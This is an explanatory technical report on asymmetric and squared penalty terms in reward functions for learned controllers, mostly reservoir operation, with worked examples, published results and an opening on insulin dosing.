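# Reward Functions with Asymmetric Penalties for Constraint Violations in Learned Control, and Their Divergence from Stakeholders' Aims

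## How a control policy is learned from a reward

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. Engineers write a reward function, a formula that scores each time step, instead of specifying what the controller should do in every situation. A training program then searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. Researchers have applied the method to board games, robot arms, elevators, household batteries and dams.

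In physical systems, an error in one direction is often worse than an equal error in the other. For example, a lake ten centimetres too high may flood somebody's cellar, while one ten centimetres too low mostly inconveniences boaters. Reward functions for such systems therefore tend to be asymmetric. Designers create the asymmetry by squaring the shortfall from a target, penalizing unsafe overshoot more than shortfall, and adding terms that apply only when the controller breaks a required limit. The reward function combines these terms into one number per time step, which may be a good or poor measure of what farmers, patients, residents or operators want from the controller.

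### A reservoir, one week at a time

For example, the manager of a dam at a lake's outlet might decide once a week how much water to release. Farmers downstream need 10 units of water a week. People who live on the shore need the lake to stay below a flood mark. The river needs at least 2 units a week left in the channel after the farmers take theirs.

*Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (Zanutto, Ficchì and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same conflict at Lake Como in northern Italy. Farms and hydropower plants downstream need more water in summer than the natural flow generally provides, so the operator stores water earlier in the year. But a lake already full in spring has less room for floodwater, which raises the risk of flooding in the city of Como, on its shore.

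The *state* is what the controller can observe when it makes a decision. For the reservoir, this is the amount of water in the lake and the week of the year, since snowmelt and crop growth are seasonal. The *action* is the decision, here how much water to send to the farmers and how much to leave in the river. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Send the farmers 10 units if the lake holds more than 40, otherwise send 7, and always leave 2 in the river" is a crude policy. A neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers that computes a release from the lake level and date is also a policy.

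Next week's storage equals this week's storage plus the inflow, minus the water the manager releases and a little evaporation. The inflow depends on rain, which nobody controls. A system whose next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance is called a *Markov decision process*. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that control engineers call the environment the plant, and that they minimize costs where others maximize rewards.

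The manager's reward for one week is:

reward = −x² − 25y² − 20b

Here x is the farmers' shortfall, which is 10 minus what they get, or zero if they get 10 or more. The overshoot y is the amount of water in the lake above the flood mark, or zero when the lake is below it. The symbol b is 1 in any week when the river gets less than 2 units, and 0 otherwise.

The first term represents the farmers. Because it squares the shortfall, it gives one large shortfall a bigger penalty than several small ones with the same total, so a policy has a reason to hedge (accept a small shortfall now to reduce the risk of a large one later). The second term represents the people on the shore. Its penalty weight of 25 makes the penalty for the first unit of water above the flood mark 25 times the penalty for the first unit missing from the fields. The third term represents the river and whoever set its minimum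 flow. It is a fixed penalty of 20, whether the river gets 1.9 units or none.

In an ordinary week the lake stands below the flood mark, the farmers get 9 units and the river gets 3. The shortfall x is 1 and the other two terms are zero, so the reward is −1. In a drought the manager might have only 8 units, giving 7 to the farmers and leaving 1 in the river. The shortfall is then 3, the lake is far below the flood mark, and the river is below its minimum, so the reward is −9 − 0 − 20 = −29. The highest possible reward is zero, which a week earns when everybody gets what they need.

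### From weekly scores to a policy

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, meaning one complete run, such as a year of weeks. The two weeks above, back to back, add up to −30. Many designers also discount later rewards. They choose a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and multiply each reward by γ once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

According to Murphy's overview, the discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run has no end and gives more weight to early rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. If each step is a week, a drought week worth −29 counts as only about −17 when it lies a year ahead. At γ = 0, only the present step counts, so a reservoir policy would earn no credit for saving water. If the run has a fixed length, γ can be 1. Pirotta, Parisi and Restelli used this value for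 reservoir runs of 100 steps in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Pareto Frontier Approximation Supplementary Material* (2014).

Rain differs from year to year, so the same policy can produce a good return or a terrible one. Training tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over all the weather that might occur, weighted by probability.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) summarizes many of the algorithms for finding a policy with a high expected return as a loop of two steps: estimate from experience how good a policy is, then use the estimate to choose a better one. For the crude rule above, a program could set the threshold at 35, 40 and 45 units, simulate a hundred years for each, and average the returns. It would then repeat the process starting from the threshold with the highest average.

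Zanutto and colleagues do something similar on a much larger scale. Their policy has many adjustable numbers instead of one, and an evolutionary algorithm proposes new settings for them. Each search tests 2 million settings on the years 1999 to 2018.

Other methods learn from single steps, without waiting for the end of a run. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi (2024), in *Fill-and-Spill*, used several of these on Folsom Reservoir, which supplies water and flood protection to Sacramento in California. Their state is three numbers, one for storage and two that place the month on a circle, so that December sits next to January. Each simulated month goes like this:

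1. The policy, a neural network, turns the state into a release. Early in training the program sometimes picks a random release instead, to find out what happens.
2. A water-balance model works out the new storage, and the reward function scores the month.
3. The program saves the state, the release, the reward and the next state in a memory.
4. From a random batch of these records, a second network (the "critic") improves its estimate of the return that follows a given release in a given state.
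5. The program adjusts the policy a little, toward releases that the critic rates higher.

Step 4 works because the return from this month onward equals this month's reward plus γ times the return from next month onward. The critic can therefore compare its estimate for one month with that month's reward plus γ times its estimate for the next, and reduce the difference. After enough of these corrections, the penalty for an empty lake in August lowers the estimated value of a large release in May.

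Nearly all of this training happens in simulation. The Folsom training ran for 30,000 episodes of 780 months each, or almost two million years of reservoir operation. Tirinzoni and colleagues point out in *Importance Weighted Transfer of Samples in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that a real dam yields only one day of data per day. A policy that learned on a real dam would also control the water poorly for its first years, putting houses on the shore at risk.

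### Costs, requirements and proxies

The reservoir formula mixes costs with requirements. A *cost* is something people want to reduce but will accept some of in exchange for enough of something else. The farmers' shortfall is a cost, because a farmer who dislikes a week at 9 units may still accept one if it saves water for August. A *requirement* has to be met. If the law requires 2 units for the river, leaving it 1 is unlawful however well the crops do.

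In a sum of penalties, the river's requirement is just a penalty of 20, which is on the same scale as the other terms and can be traded off against them. The alternative is a constraint, a condition outside the sum that the chosen policy must meet.

*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025), a collection of simulated test problems, treats the two kinds of constraint differently within one model of a dam with the dimensions of Lake Como's. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms, one of which is a fixed −1 for any day on which the lake rises over the overflow threshold. A policy can therefore let the lake overflow and still gain overall if the other terms make up for the penalty. The minimum release of 5 cubic metres per second is instead enforced by the simulator. When the lake is in its normal range and a policy sets a release below the minimum, the simulator releases the minimum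 anyway, whatever the weights. (A separate term also penalises the policy for setting the release too low.) The minimum no longer applies once the lake falls to a critical level, at which point the simulator releases nothing.

The limits can change. Zanutto and colleagues report that new regulations raised Lake Como's minimum flow from 5 to 22 cubic metres per second. Its flood threshold has fallen from 1.24 to 1.1 metres because the lowest square on the waterfront is sinking.

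The costs and requirements stem from the *true objective*, which is what the stakeholders want from the controller, whether or not anyone has written it down. A reward function that takes its place is a *proxy reward*. In the running example, x measures water, but farmers want a harvest. *Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a closer proxy, a reward based on potential rice and wheat production along with hydropower and flood damage, though potential production is still not a farmer's income. The running formula also leaves out some interests entirely, such as navigation and tourism. Low water in summer harms both on Lake Como, so Zanutto and colleagues count the days of low water as a separate objective.

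Someone has to choose the terms of the reward function and their weights. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) complain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that an engineer usually does this, guessing at the preferences of the people who ought to decide (for a reservoir, perhaps a government). Training uses only the resulting formula, so a policy can score well on this proxy and still serve the true objective badly.

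### Reservoir rewards in published work

Researchers do use formulas about as short as the one above. The reward of Tirinzoni and colleagues has two terms:

reward = −α × max(0, s − f) − β × (max(0, d − a))²

Here s is the water in storage, f is the flooding threshold, d is the demand and a is the release. "max(0, …)" means "this amount, or zero if it is negative", so the first term is the weighted amount by which storage exceeds the flooding threshold, and the second is the weighted square of the amount by which the release falls short of demand. The weights α and β vary between simulated reservoirs to represent places with different priorities.

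Later papers reused the problem. *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets the demand at 10, the flooding threshold at 300 and both weights at 0.5. A day with 302 units in the lake and a release of 7 would then score −0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 9 = −5.5, before a rescaling that only helps training run smoothly. *Lifelong Hyper-Policy Optimization with Multiple Importance Sampling Regularization* (2021) also squares the flood term, which makes it the closest to the running example. As printed, its other term penalizes releasing more than the demand rather than less, which looks like a sign error. Pirotta and colleagues square neither term, and they keep the two as separate rewards because they want a range of policies with different trade-offs.

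The Folsom reward is just as compact:

reward = GP − D² + P

GP is the power generated, in gigawatt-hours. D is the supply deficit, in thousands of acre-feet. P is a negative number that applies when the reservoir departs from its system requirements, and Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi chose it so that spilling more than the downstream channel can carry is penalized far more heavily than a deficit. The equation combines squaring, a heavier penalty on the dangerous side, and a conditional penalty. It also adds gigawatt-hours to squared thousands of acre-feet without weights, so as written, the choice of units determines the trade-off between electricity and irrigation.

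Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi argue that their simple reward makes the values that training produces easier to understand, and that anyone with a formula closer to the stakeholders' objectives could use it instead without changing the learning method. They square the deficit because, they say, large deficits are disproportionately worse than small ones.

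## Squaring the shortfall

The farmers' term in the reservoir formula is −x², where x is the shortfall. With T for the target release and R for the actual release, the penalty is:

penalty = (max(0, T − R))²

If the farmers want 10 units, a release of 7 incurs a penalty of 9, and releases of 10 or 13 incur none. Without the "max", the formula is ordinary squared error, and a release of 13 incurs the same penalty as a release of 7.

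Whether a surplus deserves a penalty depends on what the target means, which hydrologists debated in the late 1970s. *Short-Term, Single, Multiple-Purpose Reservoir Operation* (Datta and Burges, 1984) recounts the dispute. Vit Klemes had criticized the usual rule of releasing the full target whenever there is enough water. Jery Stedinger objected that Klemes had used an unrealistic loss function, which penalized releases above the target as well as below it. Klemes replied that "target" can mean either a level of supply that users have planned around, in which case extra water brings extra benefit, or the release at which losses are lowest, in which case a surplus does harm too. The farmers in the running example can let surplus water flow past, so a penalty on shortfalls alone suits them better.

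It is easy to leave out the "max" by mistake. *Tools for Analysis, Design, and Operation of Water Supply Storages*, by Turner, Ng and Galelli, documents a current R package that computes release schedules for reservoirs. Its penalty for water supply is (target − release)/target raised to a power, which is 2 by default. Read literally, this formula also penalizes a surplus, and the multi-purpose version of the package allows releases of up to twice the target by default. That version also has a term for the lake's amenity value, which deliberately penalizes distance from a target volume in either direction, since a lake can be too full as well as too empty.

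The other obvious alternative is a linear penalty, which is proportional to x. Salaorni and colleagues use one in their model of Lake Como. They also subtract any release above the demand as a separate term with its own weight, so a designer can adjust the penalty for a surplus without changing the penalty for a shortage.

Spreading a shortage over several weeks lowers the squared penalty but not the linear one. Suppose the farmers will be 4 units short in total. If the whole shortage falls in one week, the squared penalty is 16. If it is split evenly over two weeks, the squared penalty is 4 + 4 = 8, and over four weeks it is 4. The linear penalty is 4 in every case.

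This happens because, when the shortfall is squared, each further unit adds more to the penalty than the one before. The first missing unit adds 1, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7. The *marginal penalty*, the rate at which the penalty grows as the shortfall x increases, is 2x. A penalty is *convex* when this rate rises with the shortfall.

### Why a convex penalty leads to hedging

Datta and Burges put the argument in general form. Let p and q be possible shortfalls in two consecutive periods. For any exponent β above 1, p^β + q^β is less than (p + q)^β, so two separate shortfalls incur a smaller total penalty than one combined shortfall. At β = 1, postponement doesn't change the total penalty. Below 1, the inequality reverses, and letting the shortage accumulate reduces the penalty.

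A real manager doesn't know whether the second shortage will arrive. Suppose the lake holds 10 usable units, and the farmers want 10 this week and 10 next week. Next week's inflow is equally likely to be 10 units or 4.

If the manager releases all 10 units now, a dry second week leaves the farmers 6 units short, at a cost of 36. The expected cost is half of that, or 18. If the manager holds back 2 units, this week costs 4 and a dry second week has a shortfall of 4, costing 16, so the expected total is 4 + 8 = 12. This is the lowest possible total, because the marginal cost of holding back water this week, 2 × 2 = 4, equals the expected marginal saving in the second week, half of 2 × 4.

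Under the linear penalty, releasing everything is better, with an expected penalty of 3, compared with 2 + 2 = 4 for holding back 2 units. These figures are also the average amounts of water the farmers go without, so holding back water increases their average shortage. In the wet case, they go 2 units short unnecessarily. Holding back still has the lower expected penalty under the squared version because it reduces the worst-case shortage.

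The best amount to hold back is 6P/(1 + P), where P is the probability of a dry second week. This is 1 unit when P is 0.2, and 3 units when the dry week is certain, which splits the shortage evenly. The formula is above zero for every P above zero because the marginal penalty for a squared shortfall starts at zero. A policy trained on squared shortfalls will therefore tend to trim deliveries slightly in response to slight risks. If the penalty for a shortfall of x were x + x² instead, the marginal penalty would start at 1, and the manager in this example would hold water back only when P exceeded 1/13.

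### When hedging pays

Draper and Lund (2004), in *Optimal Hedging and Carryover Storage Value*, compare hedging at a water-supply reservoir with the *standard operating policy*, the rule Klemes criticized, which releases the full target if there is enough water and everything available if there isn't. They find that hedging beats this rule only if the loss is convex and dry periods have a substantial chance of persisting.

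Drought persistence matters because saved water is useful only if the next period is also short of water. Draper and Lund describe an unusual river where very severe droughts last one period and are always followed by enough rain to fill the reservoir. Hedging never helps there, even with a steeply convex penalty, because the reservoir would have refilled anyway. This case corresponds to P = 0 in the two-week example.

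Stored water can also evaporate or spill before anyone uses it, which lowers the return on saving it. *Hedging rule for reservoir operations* (You and Cai, 2008) analyses a two-period model with evaporation and uncertain inflow. Discounting also weakens the case for hedging. With a discount factor γ, the amount to hold back in the example falls to 6γP/(1 + γP), which is zero at γ = 0.

Datta and Burges report Klemes's results for two extreme cases. With a convex loss, an enormous reservoir, no discounting and perfect knowledge of future inflows, the best policy is a constant release equal to the average inflow. With no knowledge of future inflows and an infinite discount rate, the best policy is the standard one. Real reservoirs lie between these extremes, so the exponent alone cannot determine how much a policy should hedge.

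Draper and Lund's general condition is that the last unit released must be worth as much as the last unit stored. In one of their numerical examples, delivering D units is worth 1,000D − 60D², up to a maximum useful delivery of 8. Storing S units is worth 800S − 30S², and the reservoir holds 10. With 10 units available, the standard policy delivers 8 and stores 2. The best policy delivers about 4.4 and stores about 5.6, where one more unit is worth about 467 whether it is delivered or stored.

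Solving the same equation for other amounts of water gives a simple rule. When less than 1.7 units are available, users get everything. Between 1.7 and 16.7 units, they get 1.1 units plus a third of what is available. Above 16.7 units the reservoir is full, so users get the rest, up to their maximum. Draper had earlier found that quadratic storage values like this one worked well for several reservoir systems in California. Draper and Lund conclude that where hedging is worthwhile, a straight-line rule like this is probably close to the best in many settings.

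If the delivery value rises in a straight line up to the maximum, hedging is never optimal in their model, and the standard policy is best. The curvature in the value of water to its users makes early cutbacks worthwhile.

In reinforcement learning, the critic learns the value of stored water from simulation. A simulator that drew each week's rain independently would produce too few long droughts. The critic would then undervalue a full lake, and the policy would hedge too little, even with a well-chosen reward.

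### Reliability, resiliency and vulnerability

The clearest evidence of what the exponent does comes from Hashimoto, Stedinger and Loucks (1982), in *Reliability, Resiliency, and Vulnerability Criteria for Water Resource System Performance Evaluation*. They wanted measures of how a water system fails, because two systems can have the same mean and variance over time while one drops below an acceptable level twice and the other never does.

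They define three measures:

- *Reliability* is the probability that the system is in a satisfactory state.
- *Resiliency* is the speed of recovery, calculated as 1 divided by the average length of a run of failures. It equals the chance that a failing period is followed by a satisfactory one.
- *Vulnerability* is the likely severity of a failure. In their reservoir study it is the average of the largest deficits, taking one from each run of failing years.

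For example, a ten-year record with shortages of 0, 0, 3, 5, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 and 0 has seven satisfactory years, so reliability is 0.7. The two runs of failure last two years and one year, an average of 1.5, so resiliency is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The worst deficits in the two runs are 5 and 2, so vulnerability is their average, 3.5.

The small reservoir in the study holds 40 million cubic metres and is supposed to deliver 45 million for irrigation each summer. The river brings 40 million in an average winter and 25 million in an average summer, with standard deviations of 15 and 10 million. A wet or dry season tends to precede another of the same kind, and hedging requires this persistence. The correlation is 0.65 from winter to the following summer and 0.60 from summer to the following winter.

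In winter the operator releases 5 million cubic metres for the river, if possible, and stores as much of the rest as will fit. Only the summer release is open to choice. Hashimoto and colleagues define the loss for a summer as

loss = ((T − R)/T)^β

when the release R is below the target T, and zero otherwise. Dividing by T turns the shortfall into a fraction of the target, so a summer with no irrigation water at all has a loss of 1 whenever β is above zero. At β = 0, every shortfall has a loss of 1, whatever its size.

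They used stochastic dynamic programming to find the summer policy with the lowest long-run average loss for each of ten values of β from 0 to 7. For every combination of storage and inflow on a grid, this method picks the release with the lowest sum of immediate and expected future loss. It solves the same kind of problem as reinforcement learning, but calculates the best policy for the gridded model instead of approaching it by trial and error. The results therefore show which policy is best under each exponent, without the noise of an imperfect training run.

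They then simulated 10,000 years with each policy. The table gives their results for eight of the exponents. The loss columns show the published figures, which must be percentages because no summer's loss can exceed 1. The last column, calculated for this report, is the average linear loss divided by the share of failing years.

| Exponent β | Reliability | Average linear loss (%) | Average squared loss (%) | Average shortfall in a failing year (% of target) |
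|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 29 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 19 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2.6 | 0.70 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 5.3 | 0.79 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 9.1 | 1.37 | 11 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 15 |

At β = 1, the result is the standard operating policy. The farmers get their full 45 million cubic metres in 87 summers out of 100.

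At β = 0, every failure incurs the same penalty, whatever its size. The best policy meets the target if it can. Once a failure is unavoidable, it releases as little as possible and saves the water to prevent a failure next year. This gives the highest reliability in the study, 0.93, but farmers get almost nothing in a failing summer. Fixed penalties for breaking a limit create a similar incentive. Exponents between 0 and 1 produce milder versions of this behaviour, in which the policy always meets the full target when it can but sometimes releases nothing when a modest shortage is already certain.

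The policies hedge when β is above 1. At β = 2, reliability drops to 0.62, so the farmers are short in 38 summers out of 100 instead of 13, but the average shortfall is 9% instead of 19%. Vulnerability is lowest at this value of β.

Raising the exponent above β = 2 increases vulnerability again, because the policies impose large deficits to guard against even larger ones. Hashimoto and colleagues describe some of the deficits at β = 3 as large and unnecessary. At β = 7 the farmers are short in 85 summers out of 100, and the average shortfall is larger than at β = 2. Resiliency generally falls along with reliability, so at β = 3 and above, a run of short years can last a very long time.

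Squaring the shortfall brings only a small gain, even when judged by squared loss. Moving from β = 1 to β = 2 reduces the average squared loss from 0.76 to 0.67, or about 12%, but nearly triples the number of failing years and raises the average linear loss by 40%. Cubing the shortfall (β = 3) produces a policy with a slightly higher squared loss than the standard policy, which doesn't hedge.

Besides squared loss, Hashimoto and colleagues scored every policy with a fifth-power loss, in which the worst years dominate. On that measure, going from β = 1 to β = 2 cuts the average loss by about 35%. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding a catastrophic summer could reasonably accept the additional small shortages.

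An exponent of 1.5 looks like a better compromise for this reservoir. It achieves two thirds of the reduction in squared loss, with 21 failing summers per 100 instead of 38, and barely changes the average linear loss.

### How far the results carry

These numbers come from one small reservoir with a demanding target and would be different for another reservoir. The simulated operator also chooses the release knowing the summer's actual inflow, which a real operator would have to forecast.

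Datta and Burges examined how forecast errors affect reservoir operation. They added artificial errors to two years of flow records from the Skykomish River in Washington State to create forecasts of varying quality. For a hypothetical reservoir with targets for both release and storage, they then chose a release for each five-day period as if the forecast were certain. Giving more weight to one target did not improve reliability and resiliency in the way perfect forecasts would suggest. They concluded that performance cannot be linked directly to the shape of the loss function under these conditions.

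This is only indirect evidence against the 1982 pattern. Datta and Burges varied the weights on the two targets, not the exponent, and their method ignored forecast uncertainty when choosing releases. A reinforcement learner can take that uncertainty into account if it trains on random inflows and sees only what a real operator would see. Still, Datta and Burges's result is a good reason to simulate a finished policy under realistic forecasts instead of inferring its behaviour from the exponent.

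They also point out a weakness in the vulnerability measure. Consider these two series of deficits:

- 0, 0.2, 0.6, 2.8, 0.5, 0, 0.6, 0
- 0, 0.2, 0.8, 2.6, 0.4, 0, 0.8, 0

The largest deficits in the two runs of the upper series are 2.8 and 0.6, and those in the lower series are 2.6 and 0.8. Both pairs average 1.7, so the two series have equal vulnerability. The squared deficits add up to 8.85 in the upper series and 8.24 in the lower, so the lower series has the smaller squared penalty even though its total shortage is slightly larger. Vulnerability and squared loss both depend on severity, but they can rank policies differently.

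### Is two the right exponent?

The argument for squaring is that large shortages do disproportionate harm. Draper and Lund explain that this is usually true of a large service area with many different customers, because water suppliers and their customers have many ways of saving water and tend to use the cheapest first. A small shortage uses up the cheap options, and a larger one forces people into expensive ones.

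Rough job-loss figures also support this. *Chamber Report on Water 2014* (2014), a regional business report, estimates that an 11.0% water shortage would eliminate about 6,700 jobs and a 23.9% shortage almost 34,000. The larger shortage is 2.2 times the smaller, and its job losses are about 5 times as large, close to the 4.7 times that squaring would predict. Two estimates are far too few to establish an exponent, and the report adds that the damage levels off somewhat at severe shortages, whereas a squared penalty keeps getting steeper. It also identifies duration as the key factor, because most companies can adapt to a temporary shortage.

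The argument against squaring is that it can misjudge the losses of users who need the full amount. Suppose a crop fails in any week when it gets less than 10 units. Two weeks at 8 units are then worse for its owner than one week at 6 and one at 10, but the squared penalty is only 8 in the first case and 16 in the second. In the 1982 study, a grower with a crop like this would lose it in 38 summers out of 100 under the squared loss and in 13 under the linear one, even though shortages were milder on average under the squared loss.

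Most real groups of users include both kinds. A household can skip watering the lawn with little harm, while a factory may have to stop a production line. A penalty that applies a single exponent to their combined shortfall is the same whichever of them goes short, so a policy trained on it does not learn to treat them differently.

Hashimoto and colleagues call their exponent "an artificial device" for generating policies with different trade-offs between the size and frequency of shortages, and do not claim that it measures harm. They think realistic policies probably correspond to exponents between 1 and 2, and describe these policies as having high reliability, modest resiliency and close to minimal vulnerability. This description fits the lower part of that range better than the top, where reliability is only 0.62.

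The exponent was meant to be varied. An analyst derives a policy for each of several exponents, simulates them, and shows stakeholders how often and how badly each policy would leave them short. A designer who keeps the software's default exponent of 2 skips this step and may triple the number of years with a shortfall without anyone having chosen that result.

Zanutto and colleagues square the deficit for Lake Como from 1 April to 10 October and use a linear penalty for the rest of the year, a pattern they tuned to imitate the lake operator's preferences. Because the exponents differ and the deficit is measured in cubic metres per second rather than as a fraction of demand, the choice of units also affects how much one season counts relative to the other. A deficit of 10 cubic metres per second has a penalty of 100 in summer and 10 in winter, but if the deficit were measured in units of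 ten cubic metres per second, both penalties would be 1.

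## Charging more for overshoot than for shortfall

Squaring alone gives an overshoot and a shortfall of the same size the same penalty, even when one is much more harmful. In August 2020, heavy rain followed a long drought in South Korea, and a dam near the Seomjin River overflowed. Engineers Ireland's *Dams run smarter thanks to leveraging of artificial intelligence by engineers* puts the damage at more than 100 billion won (€70 million) and links the flood to a water level six metres above the norm. The extra water would have been useful if the drought had continued.

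Designers express this difference with a penalty weight on the dangerous side. Let L be the amount of water in the lake, M the amount at the flood mark, and w the weight:

asymmetric linear penalty = w × max(0, L − M) + max(0, M − L)

asymmetric squared penalty = w × (max(0, L − M))² + (max(0, M − L))²

Only one of the two terms can be positive at a time. With w = 25, a lake 2 units above the mark incurs a linear penalty of 50 or a squared penalty of 100. A lake 2 units below it incurs penalties of 2 or 4, respectively.

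The weight of 25 comes from the formula in the running reservoir example, where the other main term measures water missing from the fields. Here the shortfall is the empty space below the flood mark, a proxy for water the farmers may lack later. The effect of the weight is easier to see this way because both terms measure the same quantity.

### How uncertainty produces a safety margin

The weight matters because the manager can't set the lake level exactly. With exact control, the best choice under either formula would be the flood mark, whatever the weight. Suppose the lake ends the week anywhere from 1 unit below the aim to 1 unit above it, with every level in that range equally likely. Aiming at the mark would then cause an overshoot half the time, so the manager aims lower by a safety margin of m units.

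The linear case needs only a comparison of probabilities. Raising the aim by a tiny amount adds 25 times that amount to the penalty in weeks when the lake overshoots, and subtracts that amount once in all other weeks. If P is the probability of an overshoot, the two effects balance when

25P = 1 − P, so P = 1/26

The outcomes cover a range of 2 units, and the top 1/26 of that range is 0.08 units wide. The best aim is therefore 0.92 units below the mark.

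With squared penalties, the effect of raising the aim also depends on how far the lake is from the mark. The best aim is the one at which 25 times the average overshoot equals the average shortfall, counting weeks without an overshoot or shortfall as zero. An overshoot happens with probability (1 − m)/2, and its average size when it happens is also (1 − m)/2, so the average over all weeks is (1 − m)²/4. The same reasoning gives an average shortfall of (1 + m)²/4. Then:

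25(1 − m)² = (1 + m)²

5(1 − m) = 1 + m

m = 4/6, or 0.67

The probability of an overshoot is (1 − 0.67)/2, or one in six.

The same weight of 25 leads to an overshoot in about two weeks a year under the linear penalty and in almost nine under the squared one. The squared penalty allows more overshoots because its marginal penalty starts at zero, so the first few centimetres above the mark add very little penalty. This suits a shore where shallow water does little harm, but it poorly suits one with cellars at the flood mark.

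Repeating the calculation for other weights gives this table:

| Weight on overshoot | Squared: margin | Squared: chance of overshoot | Linear: margin | Linear: chance of overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 2 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1 in 3 | 0.60 | 1 in 5 |
| 25 | 0.67 | 1 in 6 | 0.92 | 1 in 26 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 1 in 11 | 0.98 | 1 in 101 |
| 625 | 0.92 | 1 in 26 | 0.997 | 1 in 626 |

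In this example a squared penalty needs a weight of 625 to match the caution of a linear penalty with a weight of 25.

### Quantiles, expectiles and the newsvendor

Statisticians call the linear solution a *quantile* and the squared solution an *expectile*. The weekly error stays below its 25/26 quantile in 25 weeks out of 26, and the manager leaves room equal to that quantile under the mark. With equal weights on both sides, the quantile is the median and the expectile is the mean.

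*The kth power expectile regression* defines a loss that gives quantiles when k = 1 and expectiles when k = 2. If r is the outcome minus its estimate, the loss is τ|r|ᵏ when r is zero or positive and (1 − τ)|r|ᵏ when r is negative, where τ lies between 0 and 1. The ratio τ/(1 − τ) acts as the penalty weight, so a weight of 25 corresponds to τ = 25/26.

The quantile version goes back to *Regression Quantiles* (1978), in which Bassett and Koenker extended a simple minimization problem that yields ordinary sample quantiles to linear regression. In *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing* (1987), Powell and Newey did the same with squared errors. They recommended their estimators as similar to regression quantiles but much simpler to calculate. Both papers are about estimating quantities from data, but a controller that minimizes the same loss ends up aiming for the same values.

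Economists had studied the linear problem much earlier. In the *newsvendor problem*, a seller orders newspapers before knowing the day's demand and cannot sell the leftovers. The best order is large enough to meet demand with probability *s*/(*s* + *l*), where *s* is the cost of being one copy short and *l* is the cost of one leftover copy. For the lake, the empty space is the stock and the incoming water is the demand. The penalty is 25 for each unit of space lacking and 1 for each unit unused, so there should be enough space 25 times in 26. The problem seems to date from 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth calculated how much cash a bank should hold against random withdrawals.

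With a linear penalty, the weight alone determines how often overshoot occurs, provided the errors have a continuous distribution. A designer who will accept one overshoot in 100 weeks can therefore set the weight to 99. With a squared penalty, the frequency also depends on the shape of the error distribution. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation as in the example, a weight of 25 leads to overshoot about one time in nine, instead of the example's one in six.

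The linear penalty's weakness is that it fixes how often overshoot occurs, regardless of its size. If the worst 1% of weeks became ten times worse, the best aim under the linear penalty would not change, while the best aim under a squared penalty would be lower. A designer who worries about rare, enormous floods therefore has a reason to square the overshoot and raise its weight.

### A higher score with more overshoots

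In the example, the manager could rule out overshoot by aiming a full unit below the mark. That would raise the expected penalty from 0.93 to 1.33 under the squared penalty and from 0.96 to 1.00 under the linear one. Training that maximises the expected return therefore moves away from the safe aim in both cases, and does so more reliably the better it works.

Sseguya and Jun (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Reservoir Operation and Flood Risk Mitigation*, applied three learning algorithms to daily records from 1993 to 2022 for the Soyang River Dam in South Korea. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps, earned the highest cumulative reward and changed its actions least erratically, but it also broke the flood-control limit six times. Deep Q-network (DQN) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) broke it once each. No policy exceeded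 the dam's total capacity.

Sseguya and Jun connect DQN's single violation with the larger buffers it kept, which are safety margins in the sense used here. The abstract that reports these counts does not give the reward formula, so it is unclear whether PPO found the amount of overshoot that earned the most reward and the others were too cautious. The violations may instead have been tiny, or the reward may have measured something only loosely related to the limit. Still, anyone choosing among the three policies by cumulative reward alone would have picked the one with the most violations.

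### When the errors grow after training

The policy learns its safety margin from the errors the simulator produces during training, and the reward function does not specify one. If real errors are larger than the simulated ones, the margin is too small.

Suppose the weekly error doubles, so that the lake can finish as much as 2 units above or below the aim, and the policy keeps its old margin. Under the squared penalty the margin is 0.67, and the chance of an overshoot becomes (2 − 0.67)/4, or one in three. Under the linear penalty the chance starts lower but rises more, from one in 26 to seven in 26. Retraining on the new errors would double both margins and return the chances of overshoot to their old values.

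In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested this problem much more realistically, using simulated diabetes patients. They trained policies with eight algorithms, using a reward that penalizes low blood glucose more than high, and separate safety constraints. They trained each policy on a single patient from a given age group and diabetes type, then tested it on nine others, whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently.

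For seven of the eight algorithms, time in the healthy glucose range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points on new patients. One typical algorithm dropped from 87% to 77%, while its average risk score rose from 4.1 to 5.7, above the limit of 5 that training was meant to enforce. The eighth algorithm stayed below 40% on both old and new patients. The test runs also lasted seven days, compared with one day in training, so the change of patient may not explain the whole drop. The scores combine high and low glucose, so they don't show how much of the decline was on the dangerous side.

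### Why low blood glucose gets the steeper penalty

Insulin dosing for diabetes is probably the best-developed real case of an asymmetric reward. People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An *artificial pancreas* connects a glucose sensor and an insulin pump to a control program that picks the doses. The dangerous overshoot is too much insulin, which lowers glucose too far.

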